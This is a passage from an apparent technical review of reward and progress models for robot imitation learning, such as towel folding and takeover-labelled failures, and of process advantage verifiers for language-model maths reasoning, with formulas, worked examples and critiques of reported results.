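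Leaving the size of the change out of the labels can also be an advantage, at least for failures. *ProgressFlip* points out that a failing robot may be stalled, taking a detour or undoing its work, so an observer can know that things are going badly without knowing how fast. Assigning an exact negative number in every case would give similar-looking frames contradictory labels.

### From the curve to training weights

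ARM next scores each action chunk, which consists of 32 actions. It takes the change in progress over the chunk and adjusts it for the length of the episode:

$$\Delta G_t = (P_{t+H} - P_t)\,\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

H is 32, L is the length of the episode and $\bar L$ is the average length across the dataset. Progress goes from 0 to 1 in every finished episode, so it must rise twice as fast in a 50-second recording as in a 100-second one. Without the adjustment, chunks from short episodes would tend to get the highest scores. The adjustment makes the average gain per chunk about $H/\bar L$ in every finished episode. It also removes the credit for working quickly, because it measures each chunk against the overall pace of its own episode.

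Mao and colleagues then convert the gain into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{\Delta G - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the gains in the current training batch. The clamp sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. During training, the policy imitates each recorded chunk in proportion to its weight, so this is a form of advantage weighting.

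If a batch has a mean gain of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the weights rise from 0 at a gain of −0.02 to 1 at a gain of 0.06.

| Gain | Before clamping | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.25 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.125 |
| −0.03 | −0.01 / 0.08 | 0 |

A chunk that makes no progress gets a quarter of the full weight, and a mildly harmful one gets an eighth. The policy still learns to imitate both, though less strongly than it imitates useful chunks.

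The batch mean partly supplies the baseline that relative progress lacks, but it doesn't depend on the state, so a chunk with an average gain gets a weight of 0.5 wherever it started. The same baseline applies to separating a single towel from the pile and to carrying the folded towel to the box, so even the best action in a slow stage could fall below the mean. The equal-sized labels help with this, because a second of slow but useful work counts as much as a second of fast work.

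The supplement describes a different rule, in which gains above 0.01 get full weight and gains of zero or less get none. The gains of 0.04, 0 and −0.03 would then have weights of 1, 0 and 0, so mildly harmful chunks would have no influence. Chen and colleagues apply the same cut-offs to an almost identical formula in SARM. They chose 0.01 to match roughly the fastest 5% of their T-shirt demonstrations, which took about 90 seconds. The average towel episode lasts only 74 seconds, so the threshold is much easier to exceed here.

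The threshold for full weight may be so low that the rule just reproduces the labels. Each +1 adds 1/N to the curve, and N can't exceed the number of one-second intervals in the episode. After the length adjustment, a +1 in a finished episode is therefore worth at least 1/74 (about 0.0135). Mao and colleagues don't say how many actions the robot executes per second. At 30 per second, the rate in SARM's recordings, a chunk would last about as long as a labelled interval. Chunks with a +1 would then get full weight and the others none, except for chunks that straddle two different labels.

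An absolute progress curve is useful even though the weights use only its differences. It gives the change over any interval, which helps if action chunks and labels cover different lengths of time. It also puts finished episodes on a common scale and lets ARM's output go straight into the weighting procedure that Chen and colleagues designed for progress scores.

If the steps really are equal, a single +1 on the common scale contributes $L/(N\bar L)$ to the gain. Episodes with many pauses or setbacks have a small N for their length, so each useful second in them counts for more. In two 100-second episodes with N equal to 50 and 90, a useful second contributes about 0.027 and 0.015, respectively. This could help if recoveries in messy episodes are especially worth learning, but it also favours useful movements from clumsy recordings over the same movements from clean ones.

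### Results on the towel task

Mao and colleagues collected 972 towel-folding episodes, totaling 20 hours. Of these, 809 are expert demonstrations and 163 contain corrections of errors. They collected the corrections in the style of DAgger, in which people supply the right actions for situations the robot's own policy gets into. The researchers kept slow episodes because these often contain recoveries.

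On 50 validation recordings, ARM's root-mean-square error was about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.08 for SARM. However, in a caption on their project web page, Mao and colleagues call the reference curve "tri-state ground truth". If the error figures use the same reference, the comparison favours ARM. SARM bases its scale on the average duration of each stage, so it would have some error on a scale based on better-or-worse labels even if it tracked the task perfectly.

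The outcome detection test used 12 successful and 12 failed episodes. ARM classified all 24 correctly, while SARM misclassified two successes and one failure. The difference is only three episodes, and a detector with a true accuracy of 80% would still identify all 12 successes in about 7% of such tests. In Chen and colleagues' own test on T-shirts, SARM identified all 12 full successes and all 12 failures, so its errors on towels may not reflect a general weakness.

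The policy results are more impressive. All the policies started from GR00T-N1.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Weighting | Success | Episodes completed per hour | Folding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain behaviour cloning | 62.1% | 18 | 2.2 |
| SARM | SARM's | 78.5% | 24 | 2.7 |
| ARM | SARM's | 92.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
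| ARM | ARM's | 99.4% | 32 | 3.6 |

The folding score runs from 0 to 5. A finished towel gets 3 if its edges are 2 to 3 cm out of line and 5 if they are within 1 cm, while an unfinished one gets at most 2. The average score therefore depends on both how often the robot finishes and how neatly it folds.

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of trials. If 99.4% is a simple share of successful trials, there must have been at least 154, because one failure in fewer trials would round to 99.3% or less. One failure in 154 would be strong evidence that the final policy is reliable on this task. But the other policies may have had fewer trials, and the 92.3% could come from as few as 13, with 12 successes. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between 62.1% and 99.4%, but it is a more plausible explanation for the gap between 92.3% and 99.4%.

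Mao and colleagues credit the three-way labels with the 13.8-point improvement from 78.5% to 92.3%. But that comparison replaces the entire reward model, including its architecture and completion detector. Training ARM's architecture on subtask boundaries would have tested the labels separately. Mao and colleagues attribute the remaining 7.1 points to ARM's weighting. If they used the supplement's cut-offs, the two weighting procedures are nearly the same and differ mainly in the length adjustment.

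The higher throughput probably comes mostly from fewer failures, although they take it as a sign of more decisive movement. Assuming that "completed" means successful, 18 successes an hour at a 62.1% success rate require about 29 attempts, and 32 successes at 99.4% require about 32. Successes per hour rose by 78%, but attempts by only about 11%. That is roughly what one would expect from labels that reduce the weight of idle time but give no extra credit for faster progress.

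All these results come from one task, towel folding. An overhead camera can usually show whether a towel is getting closer to folded, but an important change to a partly inserted plug or an overtightened screw might not be visible. The experiments don't test whether people could label such tasks as easily, or whether the model could learn from the labels.

### The cost of labelling

Mao and colleagues had five annotators try two ways of labelling. In an eight-hour shift, a person could label 250 samples with the three-way labels, compared with 100 when marking subtask boundaries. If a sample is one episode of average length, each minute of video took about 1.6 minutes to label with the three-way labels and 3.9 minutes with subtask boundaries.

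*Grana*'s annotation study found no such advantage. It used 100 recordings and 12 annotators, and two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the instructions. Its quality labels resemble ARM's but mark only the poor or regressing stretches.

| Method in the *Grana* study | Minutes of work per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask boundaries | 1.1 | 96% |
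| Quality labels | 1.4 | 90% |
| Both | 1.5 | 90% |
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |

Quality labels took close to ARM's 1.6 minutes, but subtask boundaries took less than a third of the time they took in ARM's study. The 2.5-fold speed-up may therefore be due more to the difficulty of marking ARM's subtask boundaries than to a general advantage of three-way labels. The *Grana* figures support the broader case against numerical scores, which were the slowest to produce and needed revision most often. Mao and colleagues claim that different annotators give consistent three-way labels, but they report no measure of agreement.

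The ARM paper's largest claim about speed is that automatic labelling with ARM is more than 133 times faster than human baselines, but this doesn't match its own figures. ARM labels over 400,000 samples in eight hours, which is 1,600 times the human rate for three-way labels and 4,000 times the human rate for subtasks. The factor of 133 comes from dividing by 3,000, the eight-hour rate listed for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. That rate is also doubtful, because the paper elsewhere measures Qwen3-VL at 1.03 predictions per second, or nearly 30,000 in eight hours, which would make ARM only 13.7 times faster. The tasks also differed. Qwen3-VL was told to divide each video into eight stages, each occurring exactly once and in order, so it couldn't mark a setback.

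The units probably differ too. ARM makes 14.1 predictions per second, or about 400,000 in eight hours, so an automatic "sample" seems to be a single prediction. A person is unlikely to need two minutes to judge a one-second interval, so a human "sample" is probably a whole episode. At one prediction per second of video, ARM would label about 5,400 average-length episodes in eight hours, roughly 22 times as many as a person using the same labels.

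On the same assumption, one person could label all 972 episodes in about 31 hours, compared with 78 hours for subtask boundaries. That is manageable for a single task, but three-way labels for a 10,000-hour collection would take nearly 16,000 hours. This is why *ProgressFlip* rejects frame-by-frame human labels as too expensive to scale.

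## Training on time order and human takeovers

Three-way labels require someone to watch every recording, so several reward models instead learn relative progress from the order of the frames, which needs no labeling. The model receives two frames from a successful demonstration and predicts the time between them, which is positive if the second frame came later and negative if it came earlier. Swapping the frames turns a positive example into a negative one, so a dataset with no failures still supplies as many backward steps as forward ones.

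These labels still come from elapsed time, so the method depends on demonstrations that contain few slips.

### Predicting the time between two frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, use the idea in its simplest form. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the label is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a 101-frame video, TimeRewarder labels the change from frame 20 to frame 30 as +0.1 and the reverse as −0.1. It trains on short gaps more often than long ones because it later scores the change from each frame to the next.

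When the researchers removed the reversed pairs, so that the model predicted only forward progress, simulated robots trained with its scores did much worse at pushing an object with a stick and at a basketball task. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the model had started to score them as partial successes. With the reversed pairs, TimeRewarder gave better results than every other reward tested, including the simulator's own hand-written reward, on nine of ten simulated tasks.

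The justification for using time assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. If every step costs 1 and the expert takes the shortest route, the time between two frames equals the change in value. This no longer holds if the demonstrator pauses or wanders.

It also assumes that a frame shows how far the task has progressed. A hand moving toward a drawer can look the same as one moving back, and a model that receives single frames then averages the two labels, as with the matching frames in the towel episode. A short history of frames would distinguish the two moments, but Liu, Wen and colleagues list back-and-forth motion as a current limitation.

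### Measuring against the work that remains

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained on more than 4,000 hours of human and robot video. Their model, VLAC, receives two images and a written task, and predicts the time gap as a share of the time left after the first image:

$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

Going from frame 60 to frame 80 of a 100-frame video covers 20 of the 40 remaining frames, so the label is 0.5. It doesn't depend on when the recording began, so clips that start halfway through a task are usable as they are.

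Zhai and colleagues explicitly assume that every training video shows a successful and efficient execution and that progress rises with time. As an exception, they set the label to 0 if fewer than about 1% of the pixels differ between the two images. In 5% of cases, they also pair the images with an instruction from another task and set the label to 0, so that the model learns to score competent work on the wrong task as 0.

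The formula behaves oddly for backward steps late in a task. Going from frame 95 back to frame 60 gives −35/5, or −7, because so little time remained. The hops in Tan, Chen and colleagues' *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) avoid this by dividing losses by the progress already made. With Φ as progress from 0 to 1, the hop from state p to state q is

$$\mathcal{H} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{1-\Phi_p} & \text{for a gain}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{for a loss}\end{cases}$$

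The same backward step is now about −0.37. These labels require people to mark the frames where subtasks end. Each subtask gets an equal share of the progress, and progress within a subtask is assigned in proportion to elapsed time. This assumption is weaker than VLAC's because progress needs to be steady only within a subtask, although every subtask still counts the same.

Robo-Dopamine also receives images of the starting state and the goal, so it can estimate total progress in three ways. It can chain hops from frame to frame, take one hop from the start, or take one hop back from the goal. Tan and colleagues average the three estimates. On three real tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for chained hops alone, 65.7% for hops from the start and 62.5% for hops from the goal. An optional check compares the estimates from the start and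 the goal. When they diverge, the robot has probably reached a state unlike the training data, so the check reduces how much the progress estimate changes.

### STEAM's three predictors

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *STEAM*, also predict signed time offsets from demonstrations alone, but rescale them by the length of the episode:

$$\tilde\Delta = (j-i)\,\frac{L_{\max}}{L}$$

$L$ is the length of this demonstration and $L_{\max}$ the length of the longest. If the longest has 1,500 frames, a 32-frame step in a 1,000-frame demonstration counts as 48. The trained model receives only the two images, so it has to infer the pace from how much of the task was completed between them.

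This brings the score close to an advantage in the strict sense. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the comparison policy is an expert as slow as the slowest demonstration. The n-step estimate over 32 frames is then −32 plus the change in value, which the rescaled offset estimates. For the faster demonstration, the n-step estimate is 48 − 32 = +16. For a robot that stalls for 32 frames, it would be about −32. (STEAM leaves out the constant −32 because it only ranks frames.) However, the comparison policy is an imaginary expert, not the policy that the engineer wants to improve.

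A single predictor can be confidently wrong about scenes that no demonstration contains. STEAM therefore trains three predictors from different random starting points and uses the lowest score. During one retry of a towel's final fold, a predictor's score stayed near +1 while the lowest score fell below −0.5. Towel-folding policies succeeded 72.7% of the time with one predictor, 92.3% with three and 90.9% with five. These rates match 8 of 11, 12 of 13 and 10 of 11 successes, so there may have been few trials.

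The size of the offset also mattered. With two bins, which reduce the target to forward or backward, the policy succeeded in 27.3% of trials, slightly below the 33.3% for plain behaviour cloning. The 92.3% success rate came from using 32 bins. Direction alone can't distinguish fast progress from slow progress when nearly every frame moves forward. Liu, Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that equal amounts of time get equal credit, even though some phases of a task contribute more than others.

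Across four real tasks, policies trained with STEAM averaged 83.5% success, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative, TimeRewarder. STEAM also did best on I-AUROC, a failure-detection score based on recordings in which an operator took over from a failing robot. I-AUROC measures how often a frame from after the takeover scores higher than one from before it. STEAM scored 78.8 and TimeRewarder 65.1, where chance is 50.

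### A film run backwards

In a reversed towel-folding demonstration, the arms lift a finished fold, carry the edge back and lay it flat, holding both corners firmly throughout. Real failures rarely look like that. For example, the gripper may close just beside the corner, rise empty and carry on with the folding motion. These movements resemble the forward demonstration much more than the reversed one, and nothing in the training data marks them as bad, so a model trained this way will tend to give the failing robot credit for progress. STEAM takes the minimum of three predictions, which helps only when at least one predictor gets the scene right. All three learned from the same successful demonstrations, so they may share the same error.

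The earlier work showed signs of this. Tan and colleagues found that, until they used one demonstration to adapt their general model to a task, it sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones. Skipping that adaptation cut policy success from 85.0% to 63.2%.

Zhai and colleagues report more encouraging results. Given one reference example, VLAC's scores followed time order far better on successful videos (0.89) than on failed ones (0.44). But VLAC could get this result, which is for whole videos, without locating the moment when things went wrong. When *ProgressFlip* tested the released model around human takeovers, without adapting it to the tasks, VLAC's failure-detection scores were 50.0 in simulation and 48.8 on real robots.

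Liang and colleagues see a similar pattern across 27 evaluators, whose moment-to-moment scores follow how much of a recording has played more closely than the state of the task. The ordering score, or VOC, measures how well a model's scores follow the order of frames, usually in successful attempts. A good VOC can't rule out this pattern, because scores that simply rose with time would get a perfect VOC.

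### Marking where a retry begins

One response is to keep time-based labels for most of a recording and replace them around mistakes. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, call this retry-supervised value learning. Annotators mark one frame per mistake, when the demonstrator starts to correct it. The researchers chose that moment because people can disagree about when a mistake began or when the recovery was complete.

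The model predicts absolute progress. Away from the marks its target is elapsed time, t/T. Near a mark, it learns only from comparisons, on the assumption that the value falls until the correction begins and rises afterwards. If $V_+$ is the prediction for the frame that should score higher and $V_-$ the prediction for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{V_+-V_-}{T_{\text{pref}}}\right)$$

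The function σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and $T_{\text{pref}}$ sets how sharply that probability changes with the difference. The weight w shrinks as the higher-scoring frame gets further from the mark, because a more distant frame is less certain to belong to the same mistake.

Qin and colleagues trained on 30 annotated recordings for each of four real tasks and tested on 20 more. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, had the best ordering score, 0.994, but it rated the moments before a mistake above the moment of the retry only 8.6% of the time. The retry-trained model did so 74.0% of the time, with an ordering score of 0.987. Replacing the comparisons with a hand-written dip in the progress targets lowered the rate to 48.6%.

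They then weighted recorded actions by the rise in predicted value. The resulting policies succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 62.5% when the weights came from a value model like that of Amin and colleagues, and 41% for plain behaviour cloning. They ran 20 trials per task. Actions that people had marked as bad got an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 under the other value model.

Here too, subtracting absolute scores works once the labels reflect setbacks. A person still has to mark each retry, and the researchers note that the method's fall-and-rise pattern doesn't fit exploratory retries or corrections that fail. They also point out that existing collections of human corrections record when a correction starts.

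### Takeovers as labels

*ProgressFlip* (November 2026) gets its failure labels from the recorded times of human takeovers. An operator watches the robot's policy work, takes control when it is about to fail, fixes the problem and hands control back. The system logs the time of each takeover anyway. Progress should be zero or negative just before a takeover and positive just after it.

The first step is to divide every recording into the stages of the task. If a stage contains a takeover, the part of the stage before the takeover becomes a failure segment, and the part after it becomes a recovery segment. Without stages, the failure segment could include minutes of competent work from earlier in the episode.

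The model receives two frames and the instruction, and predicts the signed time offset between the frames as probabilities over 32 bins. With the usual settings, offsets range up to 64 frames in either direction, so each bin covers 4 frames. The score Δ is the average predicted offset divided by 64, so it runs from −1 to 1. STEAM's architecture is similar, but ProgressFlip uses a single predictor and doesn't compare the robot's pace with an expert's. It outputs relative progress, which policy training uses like an advantage.

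Demonstrations and recovery segments supply pairs with exact time targets, and reversed demonstration pairs supply exact negative ones. Failure pairs get only a sign, because the speed of a failure is unknown. The loss adds two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}-\log p(\text{correct bin}) & \text{demonstration or recovery pair}\\ \max(0,\ \Delta+m) & \text{failure pair}\end{cases}$$

The second line is a *hinge loss*. With the margin m set to 0.1, it is zero for any score of −0.1 or lower and grows linearly above that. The table shows example pairs with made-up predictions and leaves out a small smoothing of the time targets.

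| Pair | Target | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, 32 frames forward | +32 frames | 60% on the correct bin | 0.51 |
| The same pair reversed | −32 frames | 60% on the correct bin | 0.51 |
| Recovery, 20 frames forward | +20 frames | 25% on the correct bin | 1.39 |
| Failure, 32 frames forward | Δ of −0.1 or lower | Δ = +0.30 | 0.40 |
| Failure, 32 frames forward | Δ of −0.1 or lower | Δ = −0.40 | 0 |
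| One frame before a takeover, one after | None | Excluded from training | None |

A score of −0.9 for the second failure pair would also give zero loss, so training doesn't require the model to estimate how fast the robot was failing. The margin slightly biases the score for a robot that is standing still. The accurate score is 0, but that gives a loss of 0.1, so training pushes the score down to the equivalent of about six frames backward.

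Failure pairs make up only 1.0% to 1.5% of each training batch. They come from the same episodes as the recovery pairs, so the model can't tell the two apart by the day's lighting or table arrangement.

The rule against comparing frames across a takeover also applies when the trained model scores a recording. The model normally compares each frame with the one 32 frames later. If a takeover happens ten frames after the current frame, that later frame would show the operator's repair work, and the failing policy would get credit for it. The model therefore compares the current frame with the frame at the takeover, ten frames ahead.

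### Ordering is easy, failure detection is not

*ProgressFlip* compares seven models on held-out recordings from four simulated tasks and two real ones. In the real tasks, a two-armed robot mixes a whiskey sour in 17 stages and clears a table in 21. RynnValue and VLAC had no training on these tasks.

| Model | Ordering, simulated | Ordering, real | Failure detection, simulated | Failure detection, real |
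|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue | 80.1 | 6.2 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| VLAC | 53.2 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| Value model in the style of Amin and colleagues | 99.5 | 99.7 | 56.0 | 51.7 |
| TimeRewarder | 97.3 | 99.8 | 51.7 | 49.2 |
| SARM | 93.8 | 99.7 | 45.7 | 56.4 |
| STEAM | 99.7 | 99.6 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| ProgressFlip | 99.7 | 99.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

Every model trained on the tasks scores above 93 on ordering, and all except ProgressFlip detect failures at close to chance. ProgressFlip is clearly better, with a score of 69.8, but it still gets about three in ten comparisons wrong.

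Part of the difficulty comes from the test on the real robots, where the "before" frames come from a two-second window that ends 1.6 seconds before the takeover. Some robots may not have started to fail by then. The advantage of this gap is that a frame 32 steps later still comes before the takeover, so information about when the takeover happened doesn't help ProgressFlip here.

STEAM's score of 55.4 is well below the 78.8 in its own paper. Both papers define the real-robot windows the same way, so the gap probably comes from different tasks and recordings, and I-AUROC figures from different papers shouldn't be compared directly. Several people worked on both papers, so careless handling of a rival's method is an unlikely explanation. More importantly, ProgressFlip's training included real failures, while STEAM and TimeRewarder learn only from demonstrations. The table therefore shows the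 combined benefit of the failure data and the loss function.

The ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, partly separate the effects of time order and human takeovers. Their scores are higher than in the main test because they use frames right up to the takeover.

| Version | Failure detection, whiskey sour | Failure detection, table |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.3 | 91.8 |
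| Exact negative offsets for failures | 77.9 | 60.1 |
| Comparisons may cross a takeover when scoring | 65.8 | 78.0 |
| No division into stages | 61.4 | Training did not converge |

Assigning exact negative times to failures did little harm on the whiskey sour task but nearly ruined detection on the table task, so failure data isn't enough without a suitable loss function.

Some of the improvement from ending comparisons at a takeover could be automatic, because a shorter comparison lowers a frame's score even if the robot is doing well. At a normal pace, comparing a frame with one 32 frames ahead would give 0.5, while comparing it with one ten frames ahead would give about 0.16. But a shorter interval alone wouldn't turn a positive score negative, and the average score in the failure windows of the whiskey task went from +0.15 to −0.16. Someone using the model as a live alarm couldn't shorten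 the comparison this way, because the takeover wouldn't have happened yet.

### From scores to policies

The researchers then trained policies with scores from four of the models, using the same data and weighting method for each. The success rates below come from 50 trials per simulated task and 30 per real task.

| Source of scores | Four simulated tasks, average | Whiskey sour | Table | All six, average |
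|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | 53.5% | 23.3% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| SARM | 56.0% | 30.0% | 46.7% | 50.1% |
| STEAM | 58.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| ProgressFlip | 64.5% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 70.8% |

Most of the lead over STEAM comes from the two real tasks. The difference on the table task, 27 successes against 19, is hard to attribute to chance. The difference on the whiskey task, 23 against 18, is less certain, as are the simulated differences, which range from zero to six successes in 50. Plain behaviour cloning averaged 14.4%, but it used only the demonstrations, so its low average reflects having less data as well as the lack of weighting.

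The weighting method is new too, and it accounts for a large part of the result. Ordinary imitation spends its effort in proportion to how long each stage lasts, so a brief, difficult grasp gets little attention. Quality-difficulty weighted behaviour cloning, or QDW-BC, gives frame i in stage s the weight

$$w_i = \left(1+\frac{\hat d_s}{\bar d}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\beta}\right),\qquad \hat d_s=\frac{\text{episodes that fail in } s+1}{\text{episodes that reach } s+2}$$

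where $\bar d$ is the average difficulty over all frames, and β is 1. If 38 episodes reach the ice-scooping stage and 9 need a takeover there, its difficulty is 10/40, or 0.25. With an average of 0.10, frames in that stage count 3.5 times, before any adjustment for progress. Dividing by the episodes that reached the stage, instead of all episodes, keeps late stages from looking easy just because few attempts got that far.

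On the two real tasks, *ProgressFlip* compares this with two other ways of using the same scores and with HG-DAgger, which uses no scores. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the same formula without the stage factor, and RA-BC is SARM's weighting procedure. HG-DAgger imitates demonstrations and intervention data equally.

| Training method | Whiskey sour | Table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, demonstrations only | 0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
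| HG-DAgger | 30.0% | 46.7% | 38.3% |
| AWR | 26.7% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| RA-BC | 46.7% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| QDW-BC | 76.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |

AWR barely improves on HG-DAgger, perhaps because failing frames still get substantial weight. A normal frame with a score of 0.5 gets a factor of 1.65 and a failing frame with a score of −0.16 gets 0.85, so the policy imitates the failing frame about half as strongly as the normal one. Adding the stage factor nearly doubles the success rate.

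That factor depends on takeover counts and needs no reward model, but the other results suggest that the progress scores still matter. QDW-BC averages only 33.3% on the two real tasks with TimeRewarder's scores and 38.3% with SARM's, no better than unweighted HG-DAgger. The method apparently needs both good scores and stage weighting, although the paper doesn't test stage weighting without scores, which would have settled the question.

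The comparison may also understate STEAM's performance, because STEAM was designed for a different kind of policy training. That method tags each action as good or bad, instead of weighting it, and then prompts the trained policy for good actions. On towel folding, STEAM's scores gave 92.3% success with tags and 73.3% with AWR. ProgressFlip leads by 11.6 points under QDW-BC, but STEAM might come closer with its own training method.

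### When a takeover is a poor label

ProgressFlip and STEAM tied at 52% on one of the simulated tasks, pouring liquid into a cup. A misaligned bottle spills, and a spill can't be undone, so operators had to step in before anything went wrong. As a result, the recordings contain few clear examples of the policy entering a failure. The same would happen in tasks involving anything fragile, hot or expensive, where a reliable warning would be most useful.

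The label also depends on the operator's judgement. A nervous operator may take over from a robot that would have recovered by itself, and the frames before the takeover then count as failure, while a patient operator may wait through ten seconds of fumbling. *ProgressFlip* doesn't measure how much operators differ. Giving recovery segments exact time targets similarly assumes that the operator works as smoothly as in a planned demonstration. An operator who drops the towel during a recovery would still generate positive labels.

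Even a well-timed takeover marks only the end of a failure. The failure segment starts at the beginning of the stage, so if a robot reaches correctly for five seconds and then misses the grasp, the reach also gets negative labels. When the reach looks normal, the much larger number of demonstration pairs probably outweighs these incorrect labels. Shorter stages would reduce the problem but make the method more dependent on finding stage boundaries.

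Someone first has to list the subtasks in order and describe the cues that mark the end of each one, such as a gripper opening or a bottle returning upright. An AI agent then turns this description into a script that divides the recordings into subtasks. For the whiskey sour, the script handled all 100 demonstrations and 34 of the 40 intervention episodes, and people checked the other six by hand. This takes far less work than labelling every second, but it has to be repeated for each new task, and Mao and colleagues' three-way labels were meant to avoid that repetition.

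## Training on the reasoning steps of language models

Labels for robot recordings come from people, timestamps or takeovers, partly because it is hard to rerun a robot from the middle of an attempt. A half-written maths solution is only text, so an engineer can have a language model finish it twenty times and count the correct answers. If the model gets more correct answers when it continues from after a new line than from before it, the line probably helped.

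Setlur and colleagues introduced reward models based on this idea in October 2024, called *process advantage verifiers* (PAVs). Earlier automatic methods scored a line by the chance of success after it, so the score also depended on the quality of everything before the line. Using those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points over outcome reward models.

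### Labelling a line by finishing the solution

The process starts with *seed* solutions that a language model writes in full, with each line counting as a step. After every line, the researchers sample more completions from that point and compare the final answers with the known correct one. The share of correct completions is a *Monte Carlo estimate* of Q, which means an estimate from random samples. Since steps in text are deterministic, the advantage is the Q of the new line minus the Q of the previous one:

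$$A(s_h,a_h)=Q(s_h,a_h)-Q(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

If 2 of 20 completions sampled before a line succeed and 4 of 20 sampled after it succeed, the estimated advantage is +0.10. With only 20 completions, this estimate is very noisy. If the true chances of success are 0.10 and 0.20, the estimated advantage will be zero or negative about a quarter of the time.

A network trained on many such labels can average out some of the noise. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 9B, an open language model from Google, on more than 300,000 partial solutions for each base policy, with 20 completions per partial solution. Despite the name "advantage verifier", the network predicts Q, and the advantage is the difference between two predictions. Amin and colleagues also compute advantages from differences between learned values for their laundry robot. In both cases, noise in the predictions makes small changes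 hard to detect.

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training treats K successes out of N as the exact chance of success. Their model instead predicts a spread of plausible chances (a Beta distribution) and is trained to make the observed count likely under that spread. It therefore outputs both a score and a measure of the score's reliability. When the researchers used the model to choose among 16 solutions to maths problems with images, average accuracy across four underlying models was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with scores trained on K/N. However, the reliability measure applies to one score at a time. An advantage depends on two scores whose errors may be correlated, so the measure doesn't directly show how far to trust an advantage.

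### Ranking half-written solutions

*Beam search* samples several next lines for each of a fixed number of partial solutions, keeps only the best candidates, and repeats. In Setlur and colleagues' example, the search keeps two candidates. Ranking by Q keeps the line that lowers a promising solution's chance of success by 0.05 and drops the line that raises the other solution's chance by 0.20, so the search loses that other solution entirely.

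The table fills in the example with made-up chances of success. The last column adds half of the advantage to Q.

| Candidate | Chance before | Chance after (Q) | Advantage | Q + 0.5 × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1, line A | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.675 |
| Solution 1, line B | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| Solution 2, line C | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |

Ranking by Q keeps A and B, while the combined score keeps A and C.

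The second choice is not obviously better, because B would be more likely than C to succeed if the model finished each candidate once. The argument for C is that A and B share all their earlier lines and may fail for the same reason, so C gives the search a separate route to the answer. Consistent with this, Setlur and colleagues found that beam search with PAVs was more likely to produce at least one correct solution than beam search with Q alone.

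The advantage term may also partly correct errors in the learned Q. The combined score predicted the final result better than the learned Q did at every step, especially early in a solution. No score based on the text so far could predict the result better than the exact Q, so the learned Q presumably had errors.

### Why the base policy shouldn't judge its own steps

Setlur and colleagues call the combined score the *effective reward*:

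$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

Here π is the base policy, which training is meant to improve, and μ is the prover policy, whose chance of success determines whether a line made progress. The weight α sets how much this measure of progress counts. The first term keeps training aimed at correct answers from the base policy itself.

The obvious choice is to let the base policy be its own prover, but in reinforcement learning this adds nothing. *Policy-gradient* training has the model write solutions, then raises or lowers the probability of each line according to its credit. Adding the same amount to the credit of every possible next line has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. Crediting lines with $Q^\pi$ is thus equivalent to crediting them with $A^\pi$, which is $Q^\pi$ minus a constant for that state. With μ = π, the effective reward is equivalent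 to

$$A^\pi+\alpha A^\pi=(1+\alpha)A^\pi$$

The average update points in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone but is 1 + α times as large, so a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

Beam search is different because it compares lines that start from different states, where the constants differ, so the base policy's own advantages can change the ranking in the example above. The argument also concerns the average update with exact values. Real training uses a limited sample of solutions, and scoring individual lines can make the estimated update less noisy even when it doesn't change the average.

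### Finding a prover that can tell lines apart

Very weak and very strong solvers make poor provers, because their advantages are close to zero on almost every line. Setlur and colleagues suggest making the prover from the base policy by giving it several tries. A *best-of-K* policy samples K solutions and returns a correct one if there is one. If a single try succeeds with probability Q, all K fail with probability $(1-Q)^K$, so

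$$Q^{\text{best of }K}=1-(1-Q)^K$$

If a line raises the base policy's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20, the prover's chance with K = 4 rises from 0.344 to 0.590, an advantage of about 0.25. With K = 32, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, an advantage of 0.03. The middle column of the table shows this case, and the other columns show a harder and an easier problem.

| K | From 0.01 to 0.02 | From 0.10 to 0.20 | From 0.60 to 0.70 |
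|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
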